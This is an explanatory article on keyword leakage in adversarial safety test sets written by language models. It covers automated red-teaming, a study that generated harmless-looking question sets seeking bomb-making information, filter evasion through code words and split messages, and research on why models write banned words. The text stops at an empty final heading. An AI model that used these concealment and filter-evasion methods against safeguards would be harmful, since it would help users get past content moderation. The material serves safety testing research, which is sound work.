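# Keyword leakage in adversarial test sets written by language models

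## What keyword leakage is and why some test sets ban words

Keyword leakage occurs when a test item contains a banned word or a close form of it. In AI safety testing, researchers use adversarial test sets, which are collections of inputs written to expose failures in a chatbot, a content filter or a classifier (a program that sorts text into classes such as "harmful" and "harmless"). In some of these sets, the inputs must express a harmful or deceptive aim without using the words that name it. Language models now write much of this material, and they sometimes include the banned words anyway.

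### How models came to write the tests

People wrote the earlier test inputs by hand, which is slow and expensive. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one language model write questions for another, a chatbot, and used a classifier to judge whether each reply was offensive. Of half a million questions, 3.7% drew an offensive reply, which came to more than 18,000 failures. The paper's human-written comparison set had 2,598 opening questions.

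The case for using models has stayed much the same since. *Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) still describes hand-written prompts as laborious and hard to scale, and *When Choices Become Risks* (2026) calls model-written inputs a scalable alternative. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *TroubleLLM*, add that inventing abusive prompts for a living harms experts' mental health.

Perez and colleagues could use a sloppy generator (the language model that writes the test items) because they needed only a few items among thousands to provoke a failure, and the duds wasted little beyond computing time. When a test set bans certain words, every item has to obey the rule, and an item that breaks it can spoil a comparison. The Perez experiment also showed how readily a generator comes to repeat a word that works. When the generator was trained with a reward for drawing offensive replies,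 the most successful version got one over 40% of the time, and 78% of its questions contained the word "invisible", as in asking what someone would do if they were invisible. The repetition did no harm there because nobody had banned the word.

### Five questions about a lighthouse

A designer who wants a test set without certain words starts with a target concept, the harmful or hidden subject that each item is meant to be about. The designer then lists the banned words, usually the concept's name and perhaps a few closely related words, and instructs the generator to write about the concept without using them. An instruction not to use a particular word is a negative constraint. If the generator follows it, the result is a set of implicit prompts, whose aim a reader has to infer. Some designers judge several items together, as Kumar and Cummings (2026) did with sets of five questions in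 *Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures*. A set that contains no banned words is an adherent set.

Take a harmless target concept, the lighthouse, and ban the word "lighthouse". An adherent set might run as follows.

1. How far out can a sailor see a lamp that stands forty metres above the water?
2. Why did masons on exposed reefs cut granite blocks so that they lock together?
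3. What does a Fresnel lens do to the glow of a small flame?
4. How much food and oil does a crew of three need for a winter without supply boats?
5. Why do neighbouring stations on the same coast flash at different intervals?

Any one of these could come from an engineering student or a pub quiz, but together they point fairly clearly to one kind of building. The set can have several kinds of flaws, and checking it against a word list finds only some of them.

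| Kind | A question that goes wrong | Does a list holding only "lighthouse" find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact leak | How tall must a lighthouse be for ships to see it twenty miles out? | Yes |
| Derived-form leak | Why did so many lighthouses lose their crews in the twentieth century? | Only if the check also compares word stems |
| Synonym | Who paid for the oil that a beacon burned each night? | No |
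| Giveaway phrase | Who lit the lamp in the tower that warns ships off the rocks? | No |

An exact leak is the banned word itself, and a derived-form leak is another word with the same stem. The distinction is familiar from Taboo, a parlour game in which a player describes a word without saying it or the other words on the card. *Adversarial Language Games for Advanced Natural Language Intelligence* (2019), which turned Taboo into a contest between an attacker and a defender, counts "bananas" as a use of "banana". The rules in *Playpen* (2025), an environment in which models play conversational games, also exclude parts of the word, so a player describing "lighthouse" could not say "light" or "house".

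Counting verbatim uses of a banned word separately from uses of related words is useful. Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Say It!*, had two models play Taboo in Italian and told them to avoid both the forbidden words and any words from the same root. One of the models, gpt-oss-20b with reasoning switched on, never wrote a forbidden word verbatim, but it did write some related words, which a check for exact matches alone would have missed.

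Keyword leakage in the strict sense covers only banned words and their close forms, so a test set that uses "beacon" still counts as adherent, even if the word makes the subject obvious. The designer can ban synonyms too, as *Playpen* does for the target word "ordinary" by also banning "common", "normal" and "plain". But each added ban makes the next synonym more likely to appear. Candussio and colleagues also tried constrained decoding, which blocks certain tokens (the word fragments from which a model builds its text) or whole words during generation, and they observe that the model then has to fall back on synonyms and paraphrase.

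A list of banned words can't handle the last row of the table, because "tower", "lamp", "ships" and "rocks" are all harmless, and a designer who banned them would have little left to ask about. In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) found real examples of such phrases when they counted the most common ones in two widely used safety test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. Each word in "without getting caught" is neutral, but the phrase signals bad intent. There is probably no sharp line between a giveaway phrase and a good clue, since an implicit prompt has to hint at its subject somehow, and this is a reason to judge these phrases separately rather than count them as leaks.

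The leak rate is the share of generated items, or of sets of items, that contain a banned word. The rate depends on which is counted. If a generator writes ten sets of five lighthouse questions, and two of the sets each contain one question with a banned word, the leak rate is 20% by set and 4% by item.

Leaks are more likely in some questions than in others. The semantic pressure on a word is the probability that the model would have produced it without a ban. The pressure towards "lighthouse" must be high for a question about who lit the lamp in a tower on the rocks, and is presumably low for one about cutting granite. Leaks therefore need not fall evenly across a test set, so they can become a confound, a second difference between two groups that could explain a result credited to the first difference. Suppose that readers guess the subject faster from one generator's questions than from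 another's, and that the first generator's questions also contain the word "lighthouse" twice as often. Those questions may be better written, or readers may be faster only because they have seen the answer.

Two other common uses of the word "leakage" can cause confusion. Machine-learning researchers often mean test data that ended up in the training data. *LLM2LLM* (2024), in which a teacher model writes training examples for a student model, checks for this by measuring how many words the new examples share with the test set, because an overlap could inflate the student's score. People who work on chatbot security also speak of a system prompt leak, when a user gets a chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions. Keyword leakage happens when the designer asks the generator to leave out a word and the word appears in the output anyway, which can occur without contaminated training data or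 any secret information.

### Why designers ban words

People who want to hide their aims have a reason to avoid obvious words. Golchin and Wetter go further and say that even minimally capable adversaries rarely use overt language, because it triggers safety mechanisms so easily. That is plausible, but the word counts behind their argument come from test sets, which cannot show how attackers behave.

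Better evidence comes from Roblox, a children's gaming platform. Kaushik and Hasan (2026), in *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, collected about two million chat messages from four games and looked closely at 94 players whose messages the platform's filter had already masked. These players went on to use code words and odd spellings, or split a message over several lines. But the filter had masked something in 88,273 messages, about 4% of the total, so many people do type words that it masks, at least the first time. A test set that bans such words therefore represents people who have learned to be careful, but not everyone with bad intentions.

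An item that avoids keywords can also fail in the opposite way from a leak, by becoming so obscure that its subject is lost. A study by Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, suggests how this can happen. It examines the habit of altering words so that people still understand them but automated moderation is less likely to. The researchers took twenty sentences of COVID-19 misinformation and swapped in more and more code words. With GPT-4o-mini, now an old model, an average of 2.7 code words was enough for half of the statements to escape detection. But after a single unfamiliar code word, the model could recover the original in only 40% of cases. The study used models in place of human readers, so the 40% doesn't measure what people would understand.

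A more practical reason to ban words is that a test item containing an explicit keyword mostly tests the part of the defence that already works. Keyword blocklists are simple and fast and catch blatant violations, as *Aetheria* (2025) notes, but they miss unstated risks. Kaushik and Hasan found this pattern on Roblox, where the filter removed isolated explicit terms but let through conversations whose intent emerged over many messages.

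Another worry is that a system can score well by spotting a keyword and ignoring everything else. The clearest measurements concern a closely related problem in tests for models that take a picture together with a text. Such a test is supposed to show whether the model understands the danger in the picture. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *VLSBench*, ran an automatic safety judge over four existing test sets, once on picture and text together and once on the text alone. In SafeBench, the judge rated 54.8% of the pairs unsafe, and 54.4% unsafe both as a pair and on the text alone. The gap was less than one percentage point in all four sets. Because the text already named the harm, a model could have passed by refusing the text without using the picture. Hu and colleagues built a replacement set of about 2,200 pairs whose texts contain no explicit harmful keywords.

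Today's models probably do more than match words against a blocklist. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) tests what predicts refusals of requests from people who defend computer systems against attack. Predictions based on keywords scored 0.572, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of the whole prompt as a list of numbers, scored 0.827. Models may well react to the meaning of a prompt more than to single words, in which case banning words removes less of the shortcut than the test's designer hopes. The sample may exaggerate the difference, though, because defenders routinely use the vocabulary of attack. A word that is equally common in refused and answered requests doesn't help predict refusals, even if it affects the model.

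### Tests that require the word

Some designers require the keyword instead of banning it. Xu and colleagues trained TroubleLLM in 2024 to write safety tests, and instructed it that the sentence "must contain the keyword". They reasoned that the safety issue in a prompt usually comes from a specific keyword, so a test item without that word would miss its subject.

They therefore measured how reliably a generator included the keyword. On an automatic score for the keyword's presence, TroubleLLM got between 0.724 and 0.838 across four topics, and ChatGPT between 0.687 and 0.743. Human annotators, who answered yes or no for each sentence, scored them 0.83 and 0.80 respectively. So ChatGPT left the word out about one time in five, even though it was plainly told to include it. These scores don't directly measure how often a model writes a word it was told to avoid, but generators are unreliable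 at both including and avoiding individual words.

*UniSAFE* (2026), a safety test for models that handle both text and images, uses the same approach as TroubleLLM. It builds its prompts around an "unsafe trigger", a short concrete phrase whose presence makes the request a violation. This is reasonable when the named thing is itself the problem, as when someone asks an image generator for a picture it must not draw, but much less so when the harm lies in an attitude or a purpose. For *TOXIGEN*, for instance, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) wanted hateful statements without swearwords or slurs, because detectors tend to miss such statements. An item that contains one of those words may be useless for this kind of test, even if it is hateful.

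## A measured case: generated question sets that named the banned word

In May 2026, Kumar and Cummings of George Mason University released a study of deception spread over several questions. They wanted sets of five questions that each look harmless but together seek information about building a bomb, without using "bomb" or similar words. They used Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 to generate 60 sets, and 13 contained a banned word.

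Those 13 leaks came very unevenly from three versions of the prompt. Knowing how the researchers arrived at those versions helps clarify what the counts can support.

### How the prompt evolved

The researchers started from ten short instructions, five for writing relevant questions and five for concealing the task. They joined one of each to make a seed template. If the task were building a lighthouse, the first instruction might be to list five things a builder must know and write a question about each. The second might be to disguise the fact that the questions are about building a lighthouse. Twenty-five pairs are possible, and the search began with eight templates.

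All ten instructions have a slot for the name of the task, so the name appears at least twice in a seed template given to the generator, once inside the request to hide it. None of the ten lists the words to avoid. Kumar and Cummings mention an instruction not to use specific words, which was presumably elsewhere in the prompt, but they don't give its wording.

Each round of the search had four steps.

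1. A language model rewords some of the instructions in a template. The rewording requests can themselves change from round to round.
2. The program throws out exact duplicates among the responses.
3. The generator answers each new template several times, and the program scores the resulting question sets with two formulas, one for deception and one for relevance.
4. A selection method called NSGA-II ranks the templates to decide which of them seeds the next round.

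When one template is better on deception and another is better on relevance, ranking them requires a decision about how to trade one score against the other. Deb, Pratap and colleagues (2002), in *A Fast and Elitist Multiobjective Genetic Algorithm*, designed NSGA-II to postpone that decision. One template dominates another if it is at least as good on both scores and better on at least one. Suppose that template W scores 1.4 on deception and 0.6 on relevance, X scores 1.3 and 0.9, Y scores 1.2 and 0.8, and Z scores 1.1 and 0.5. Nothing dominates W or X, so they form the first front. Once they are set aside, nothing dominates Y, which forms the second front, and Z comes last.

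NSGA-II fills the places in the next round front by front. When a front has more members than there are places left, the method selects those whose scores are farthest from their neighbours', which keeps the population varied. It also ranks old templates together with their rewordings, so a good template is not lost just because its rewordings are worse.

Kumar and Cummings ran ten rounds with eight samples in each. After each round they picked one sample from the front to seed the next, which gives up much of the variety that NSGA-II is built to preserve. A front has no single best member, and they give no rule for the choice. What they got was a single line of descent, from which they took three templates to compare: the best seed template, the best after five rounds and the best after ten. (In the paper these are Gen0, Gen1 and Gen2, so "Gen1" means five rounds of optimisation and not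 one.)

### What the search rewarded

Both scores depend on embeddings. A small model, MiniLM-L6-v2, turns a text into a list of 384 numbers, and the similarity S between two texts is the cosine of the angle between their lists. Texts with similar meanings should score close to 1. For a question set Q, made up of questions q₁ to q₅, and a task T, the deception proxy is

$$D=\frac{S(Q,T)}{\operatorname{mean}\{S(q_1,T),\dots,S(q_5,T)\}}$$

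D is the similarity between the task and all five questions taken together, divided by the average similarity between the task and each question alone. If the whole set has a similarity of 0.60 to "build a lighthouse" and the single questions average 0.40, D is 1.5. The idea is that a reader can identify the subject of a deceptive set only by reading the questions together. Kumar and Cummings describe D as a rough approximation.

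A generator could push up such a ratio by writing very vague questions, so the researchers added a relevance condition:

$$R(Q,T)=\mathbb{E}\left[S(Q,T)>0.5\right]$$

R is the share of a template's question sets whose similarity to the task is above 0.5. If a template produces eight sets and six pass the threshold, R is 0.75.

### The leaks, template by template

The paper lists how many sets each template produced and how many remained after the researchers removed those with banned words. The difference is the number of sets that contained a banned word.

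| Template | Sets generated | Adherent sets | Sets with a leak | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best seed template | 19 | 18 | 1 | 5.3% |
| Best after five rounds | 22 | 11 | 11 | 50.0% |
| Best after ten rounds | 19 | 18 | 1 | 5.3% |
| All three | 60 | 47 | 13 | 21.7% |

The generator named the banned word in 13 of the 60 question sets it wrote, or 21.7%. Kumar and Cummings report an error rate of 18.6% and describe it in their conclusion as a share of the generated sets, but they divided by 70, which includes ten harmless control sets that they wrote by hand. Because the sample is small, the 95% Wilson interval (a standard range of uncertainty for a proportion) around the 21.7% rate is wide, from about 13% to 34%.

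These rates are per set. If each of the 13 sets had just one offending question, the leak rate per question would be 13 in 300, or 4.3%. The researchers left the 13 sets out of their analysis of human ratings but kept them as examples for training a detector.

Splitting the total by template matters more than correcting the denominator. None of the three templates had a leak rate near 21.7%. The middle template leaked in about half of its sets and the other two in about one set in twenty, so the average mostly reflects how many sets the researchers drew from each. If they had drawn 40 sets from the middle template and ten from each of the others, the average would have been about 35% with the same three leak rates. The Wilson interval has the same weakness, since it treats all 60 sets as draws from one source with one rate.

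The middle template very probably had a higher leak rate than the seed template. If their leak rates were the same, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about twice in a thousand tries, according to Fisher's exact test.

The data can't show that optimisation causes leaks, because each stage of the search has only one template. The effect of five rounds of optimisation can't be separated from the effect of that template's particular wording. A rewording may have happened to weaken the request for concealment, or to repeat the name of the task once more. Drawing another thousand sets from the same template would measure its leak rate very precisely but would reveal nothing more about optimisation in general. The last row of the search also counts against a simple causal explanation, since five further rounds brought the rate back down to where it started.

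This study ran only one independent search. A proper test would repeat the whole search from several seeds and compare many templates from each stage.

### Could the scoring have favoured leaks?

One possible explanation is that the scores made leaky templates look good. This is an inference from the two formulas, and Kumar and Cummings did not test it.

Neither D nor R penalises a banned word. The paper's introduction mentions trade-offs between deception quality and "policy adherence", but both formulas measure only similarity to the task, and naming the task is an easy way to increase that similarity. NSGA-II could have taken the ban into account. Deb and colleagues included a rule for constraints, under which a candidate that satisfies them always ranks above one that doesn't, and of two that violate them, the one with the smaller violation ranks higher. Under this rule, a template whose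 sets contained no banned words would have ranked above any template that leaked, however well the leaky one scored on deception. Kumar and Cummings describe no such step in the search, and they marked the leaky sets afterwards.

A toy example shows the effect on R. Assume that the embedding of a whole set is the plain average of its five question embeddings, and that any two questions have a similarity of 0.40. Five vague questions about a lighthouse, each with a similarity of 0.30 to the task, then give the set a similarity of 0.42, which fails the 0.5 threshold. The set scores higher than its individual questions because averaging cancels some of what is peculiar to each. Replacing one vague question with "How thick must the walls of a lighthouse be?", at an assumed similarity of 0.80, raises the set to 0.55, and it passes.

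D is less straightforward. Call the average of the five question embeddings μ, and scale each question's embedding and the task's to length 1. The similarity of the whole set to the task is then μ·T divided by the length of μ, while the average similarity of the single questions is just μ·T. Dividing one by the other removes the task altogether, and D is 1 divided by the length of μ. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Pooling and Semantic Shift*, derived a formula for that length, which for five questions gives

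$$D=\frac{1}{\lVert\mu\rVert}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1-0.8\,C}}$$

where C is the average cosine distance (1 minus the similarity) between pairs of questions. In the toy example C is 0.6 and D is 1.39, with or without the explicit question. This is an awkward result for a measure of deception. Under plain averaging, D rewards a set whose questions are unlike one another, whatever they are about, and a banned word matters only if it changes how alike they are. If the explicit question also resembled the other four more closely, at 0.55 instead of 0.40, D would fall to 1.33.

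Real embedding models only approximate a plain average. Lee, Goel and Ramchandran (2024), in *Quantifying Positional Biases in Text Embedding Models*, tried to rebuild the embedding of a document from those of its sentences, and a weighted sum accounted for 87.6% of the variance on average. Earlier sentences tended to get more weight, even after the researchers had shuffled them, although the correlation between position and weight was weak (between −0.08 and −0.13). *An Empirical Study of Position Bias in Modern Information Retrieval* (2025) found a similar tendency in a newer model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large. On one dataset, whole texts had a similarity of 0.87 to their opening segment and 0.73 to their last. *What is in a name?* (2025) reports that embedding models also seemed to give more weight to the names that stories share than to their narrative structure. Lee and colleagues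 did not test MiniLM, and a character's name isn't a banned word, so this evidence only indirectly supports the idea that one question can count for more than a fifth of the set.

Suppose that it does. In the table below, the first question carries 10%, 20% or 40% of the weight, and the other four share the rest equally. Those four are indirect, each with a similarity of 0.40 to the task. The first is either indirect (0.40) or explicit (0.80). Any two questions again have a similarity of 0.40 to each other.

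| Weight of first question | S(Q,T), all indirect | S(Q,T), first explicit | D, all indirect | D, first explicit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.55 | 0.61 | 1.38 | 1.26 |
| 20% | 0.55 | 0.67 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| 40% | 0.54 | 0.76 | 1.35 | 1.57 |

When the explicit question carries 40% of the weight, it raises the similarity of the whole set more than it raises the average of the parts, and D rises from 1.35 to 1.57. When it carries only 10%, D falls. The whole set's similarity to the task rises in every row, so in this example R never penalizes a leak, while D may penalize or reward one.

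The scoring could have favoured leaks, but the observed counts give this only modest support. If it had favoured them strongly and consistently, the template after ten rounds should also have leaked often, but it leaked in only one of 19 sets. However, when each template is a revision of the previous one, a single chance rewording can introduce or remove the tendency to leak.

The 22 sets from the middle template would allow a more direct check. They all came from the same prompt and half of them leaked, so one could compute D and S(Q,T) for each set and see whether the leaky half scored higher. If it did not, that would count against this explanation. Kumar and Cummings say they are preparing the prompt templates for release, but they have withheld the full set of generated questions to prevent misuse, so for now only they can run the comparison.

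### The software and the generator

In addition to instructions, the researchers used Outlines, a software library for constrained generation. They state that it secured both the five-question format and the absence of prohibited words, but in the next sentence they explain how they marked the sets that contained such words. The library may have enforced only the format, or it may have blocked the exact word but let other forms through. The paper doesn't make clear which happened, and it doesn't separate leaks of the exact word from leaks of derived forms.

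The generator is also old and small. According to Mistral AI's page for the model, *Mistral 7B* (2023), this version has seven billion parameters, dates from December 2023 and was retired in March 2025, more than a year before the study came out. Mistral AI's *Model Card for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2* describes it as a quick demonstration without any moderation mechanisms. Kumar and Cummings chose it mainly because it needs little computing power. They ran it at a temperature of 1, so it sampled words according to its own unadjusted probabilities and occasionally produced an unlikely one.

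A newer generator might well leak less, but neither its age nor its size is enough to show that it will. In Candussio and colleagues' Italian Taboo games, newer open models told to avoid listed words did so in 72.2% to 97.4% of descriptions. Gemma-3-4b, which is smaller than the Mistral model, avoided them in 91.2%. Those figures are for single descriptions of up to 30 words, whereas a set of five questions gives the generator five chances to use a banned word. If Gemma's failure rate of 8.8% applied independently to each question, about 37% of sets would contain a leak.

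## Why a model writes a word it was told to avoid

A generator can reveal what it was supposed to conceal even when no word has been banned. Researchers who need examples for training a classifier often tell a language model which class to write for, and the text then tends to contain clues to the class, a problem called label leakage. Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024), in *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, found it in new items that GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote for BoolQ, a dataset of passages with yes-or-no questions. Many of the questions contained "only", "just", "few", "not" or a similar word, and the answer to those was often no. For example, one asked whether the Mars Exploration Rover mission only involved one rover, and a reader could guess that the answer was no without seeing the passage.

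Such words turned up in 230 of the 1,000 questions that GPT-3.5 wrote from a topic alone, against 31 in the original data. The researchers trained RoBERTa, a smaller language model, on the generated questions and tested it on real ones. Its F1 score, a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect, was 0.19, compared with 0.77 after training on original data. They suspected RoBERTa had learned to look for keywords instead of reading the passage, so they had the generator reword each question as people would type it into a search engine, and the score rose to 0.77.

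The keywords can hardly explain the whole rise, because 208 of the reworded questions still contained one. When the prompt included three examples, rewording cut the number of questions with a keyword from 90 to 30, yet the score fell from 0.55 to 0.51. Rewording must have changed something else as well, perhaps clues that were not on the list. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but the difficulty is general. An instruction about what to write affects word choice throughout. A model that has to write about lighthouses will produce words associated with lighthouses, and a ban on those words has to work against the instruction.

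### How semantic pressure predicts failure

A model is most likely to write a banned word when it would have been very likely to write it without the ban. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) measured this relationship in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model about as large as the Mistral generator that Kumar and Cummings used. Rana, an independent researcher, later reran every experiment to correct a series of errors, which changed many of the results.

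The test used 2,500 fill-in-the-blank prompts, each with one natural answer, such as "The largest planet in our solar system is ___". The model had to answer in one word, either with no other restriction or with an instruction not to use the natural answer (here "Jupiter"). Rana sampled 16 answers to each prompt with that instruction, 40,000 in all, and counted how often the banned word appeared.

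The semantic pressure on a banned word X, written P₀, comes from the prompt without the ban:

$$P_0=\sum_{s\in S(X)}P(s\mid\text{prompt})\cdot P(\text{word ends}\mid\text{prompt},s)$$

S(X) is the set of spellings of X, which differ in capital letters or a leading space. If a model gives "lighthouse" a probability of 0.60 and "Lighthouse" 0.25, and the word ends there 96% of the time, P₀ is (0.60 + 0.25) × 0.96, or about 0.82. Because of the second factor, "lighthouse" followed by a full stop counts towards the pressure but "lighthouses" does not, so the measure covers only exact leaks, not derived-form leaks.

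Rana fitted a logistic curve to the results, where p is the probability that the banned word appears despite the ban:

$$p=\sigma(-2.95+2.76\,P_0),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

As pressure rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the expression in brackets rises from −2.67 to −0.47, and p rises from about 6% to about 39%. The measured rates follow this curve only loosely.

| Semantic pressure | Prompts | Measured failure rate | Curve at the middle of the range |
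|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | 6% |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | 11% |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 17% |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 27% |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 39% |

About three-quarters of the prompts fall in the lowest or highest pressure range, so the middle of the curve is based on relatively few. The measured failure rate barely changes as pressure rises from 0.4 to 0.8, then doubles. Rana also notes that single prompts vary widely around the curve, so pressure predicts the average failure rate of many prompts better than the rate of any one. Rana compared different prompts instead of raising the pressure on the same one, so some of the slope may reflect other differences between prompts, such as whether they involve completing an idiom or recalling a fact.

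The ban worked more than half of the time even in the highest range, where the model had to give up the obvious answer to comply.

### What happens in the late layers

Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct processes a prompt in 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27. Each layer adds its output to a running internal state, and the state after the last layer determines the probability of every possible next token. Rana looked for the point in this process where prompts on which the ban worked begin to differ from prompts on which it failed. A prompt counted as a failure if the banned word was the model's most probable answer despite the ban, as it was for 624 of the 2,500 prompts.

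At the same level of pressure, the ban lowered the word's probability far less in failures than in successes. For the 1,071 prompts whose banned word is a single token, Rana puts the overall gap between the two groups at 0.67 in probability. Rana acknowledges that some of this gap follows from how failure is defined, since a prompt can only be a failure if the word's probability under the ban is high.

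To find where the difference arises, Rana converted the internal state after each layer into word probabilities, as if the computation had ended there. The banned word gained noticeable probability only in the late layers, which is also where the failures diverged from the successes.

Attention and feed-forward parts have opposing effects on the banned word's score in layers 22 to 27. The attention part of each layer brings in information from elsewhere in the prompt, including the ban, and the feed-forward part transforms the state at a single position. The feed-forward parts raised the score whether or not the ban worked, while attention in the last few layers lowered it. In the final layer, for prompts with a pressure of at least 0.8, the feed-forward part added 9.7 to the score when the ban worked and 12.4 when it failed. Attention subtracted 1.2 when the ban worked and 0.8 when it failed.

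These scores are logits, so one extra point multiplies a word's odds by about 2.7 if nothing else changes. The feed-forward difference therefore multiplies the odds by about 16, and the attention difference by about 1.5. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly the same in both groups, so the failures did not start out with a stronger push towards the word.

Rana tested for causation with activation patching, which copies part of the internal state from one run of a model into another. The test covered 250 prompts, half of them failures. In each run with the ban, Rana took the state after one layer, at the position where the answer begins, and replaced it with the state from the run without the ban.

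Replacing the state after any layer up to 17 had almost no effect. In successes, the word's probability rose by at most 0.07 when the state was replaced after any one of layers 20 to 25, by 0.24 after layer 26, and by 0.38 after layer 27. In failures, the probability fell by up to 0.15, with the largest drop around layer 24.

The result for layer 27 adds little, because replacing the final state reproduces the probabilities that the model gives without a ban. When the model avoided the banned word, replacing the state after layer 25 hardly mattered, which suggests that the last two layers can apply most of the suppression by reading the ban from elsewhere in the prompt. When the model failed to avoid the word, the state several layers earlier already favoured it more with the ban than without it.

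The sample exaggerates how often the ban itself seems to promote the word. Rana drew equally from the five ranges of pressure, so only about a fifth of the patched failures came from the highest range, which contains 70% of all failures. The sample therefore overrepresents failures at low pressure, in which the ban typically raises the word's probability.

### Does naming a word make it more likely?

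In Rana's study, models told to avoid a word usually directed more attention to the banned word than to the words "do not". Rana found this pattern in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so it can't explain why bans fail. In the first version of the study, Rana had checked only the failures and, based on this pattern, attributed 87.5% of them to priming. This popular explanation holds that naming a word in order to ban it makes the model more likely to write it.

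A more direct sign of priming is that the word's probability is higher with the ban than without it.

| Effect of the ban on the word's probability | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| Raised it | 27% | 13% |
| Left it unchanged or lowered it by up to 0.1 | 33% | 33% |
| Lowered it by more than 0.1 | 40% | 54% |

These figures also mean that the ban failed on 41% of the prompts where it raised the word's probability and on 22% of the rest. A rise is a warning sign, but almost three-quarters of the failures happened without one. In the largest group of failures, the ban lowered the word's probability, but not enough to keep the model from writing it.

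The table counts any rise, however small, so some of the rises may be noise. Rana found that processing the same prompt in a different batch shifted probabilities by a median of 0.003 and occasionally by much more. The table may also miss some effects of naming the word. The ban both names the word and forbids it, so naming it could have some effect even in prompts where the probability fell overall.

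In *Llama See, Llama Do*, Niu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) studied prompts that mention a word without banning it. They put a sentence, or just one random word, in front of a factual question and measured the probability that the model would answer with the mentioned word. That probability rose in all five models they tested, even when the word had nothing to do with the question. It could rise 10-fold to 100-fold, but it usually started between 0.00001 and 0.001, so even a hundredfold increase could leave it at only 0.001.

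An explicit ban can easily outweigh an effect of that size. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, gave Llama-2-chat factual statements to complete and forbade either the right answer or a wrong one. For facts that the model knew, forbidding the right answer cut its odds more than 1,000-fold on average. But a word with a probability of 99.9% has odds of about 1,000 to 1, so after a 1,000-fold cut the model would still write it about 50% of the time.

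Mentioning a word can also make a model less likely to write it, the opposite of priming. When the prompt banned the unrelated word "floor", Llama-2-chat placed the Golden Gate Bridge in California with a probability of 96.3%. When Wang and colleagues also described the assistant as "from California" in the prompt, the probability fell to 17.7%, because the parts of the model that suppress banned words reacted to "California" even though it wasn't banned.

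*Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) makes the strongest claim for priming, but its evidence is weaker than its abstract suggests. It reports that bans made the forbidden word more likely across nine open models, apart from GPT-OSS-20B, which showed little of the effect or the reverse. Its main measure compares the word's probability soon after the ban with its probability after a long stretch of other text, up to 1,024 tokens. Both prompts contain the ban, so the comparison can't show whether the word would have been less likely without it. The word may be more likely soon after the ban only because the prompt mentioned it more recently. The researchers also ran matching prompts without a ban, but the main comparison doesn't use them.

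Naming the banned word may not be the main problem, since a ban that named it worked as well as one that only described it in a test on Llama-3.1-8B. Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, tried both kinds of ban with 17 concepts. One prompt asked for a description of an arctic environment and banned either "white bear" or any allusion to a large white mammal living in arctic regions. The concept was mentioned in 10.0% of the descriptions written with no ban and in none of those written under either kind of ban.

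This is evidence, though not very strong, against the idea that naming a word backfires. Each condition had only 136 prompts and the pressure was low to begin with, so the test could easily have missed a small difference. Also, according to the paper, its analyses of bans exclude any text that contained the banned concept. If that rule applied to these counts, they could only have been zero.

Ramnauth and Scassellati could still detect the banned concept using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations. The probes picked it up less strongly than a concept the prompt had asked for, but much more strongly than one that was absent from the prompt. The same was true when the ban never named the concept, including in Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B. In Llama, the descriptions themselves drifted towards the banned concept by the same small amount whether or not the ban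 named it.

Something similar happens in much larger models. In Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), telling Claude not to think of a concept left the concept less active inside the model than telling it to think of the concept, but much more active than not mentioning it at all. That activity may not reach the output. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Claude models wrote out a given sentence while instructed not to think about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums". The Claude 3 models still represented the word above the baseline in their final layer, but in Opus 4.1, a later model, the representation had faded to the baseline by that layer.

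Newer models may therefore be better at keeping such a word out of their text. But copying a sentence doesn't itself make a model likely to write "aquariums", so it is a much easier test than writing five questions about a banned subject.

### Why the name of a topic is hard to avoid

None of these studies measured the pressure to use a topic's name when a model writes questions about that topic. The pressure is probably high, at least at certain points in a question. A question has to refer to its subject, and the name is usually the shortest and most common way to do so. In a prompt about lighthouses, "lighthouse" is an obvious continuation of "How tall must a". An instruction to make the questions relevant also favours questions that refer to the subject directly.

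The nearest evidence comes from the Taboo games of Candussio and colleagues. When the models did not know which words were forbidden, between 66% and 75% of their descriptions broke the rules. Describing a thing differs from asking about it, but both tasks call for the words most closely tied to the subject.

The prompt also makes the banned word more likely, because it has to specify the topic. Rana suggests banning a category instead of a word, such as all cities instead of "Paris", but has not tested this. It would help little in a template like those of Kumar and Cummings, because the name of the task also appears in the other instructions. The designer would have to describe the lighthouse everywhere without naming it. If the generator writes "lighthouse" in its first question, the word is then in the context for the other four. The results of Niu and colleagues suggest that this makes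 a second use more likely, so leaks may cluster.

On Rana's curve, one direct question can be more likely to leak the word than four indirect questions together. Suppose that a set has four indirect questions, each with a pressure of 0.1, and one direct question with a pressure of 0.9, and that each question has one point at which the word could appear. If the questions leak independently, the chance of a leak is 23% for the four indirect questions together, 39% for the direct question, and 53% for the whole set.

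Those numbers are only an illustration, because the curve comes from one small model that gave one-word answers. In most of Rana's prompts, the banned word was the only good answer, so the model could comply only by giving a worse one. A model that writes whole questions can use "the tower" or "it" instead, which should make a ban easier to follow at the same pressure. But a longer text has more places where the banned word fits, and a model that avoids the word at the start of a question can still write it a few words later. Rana's prompts also banned only one word each, while test designers often ban several.

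## How leaks are counted

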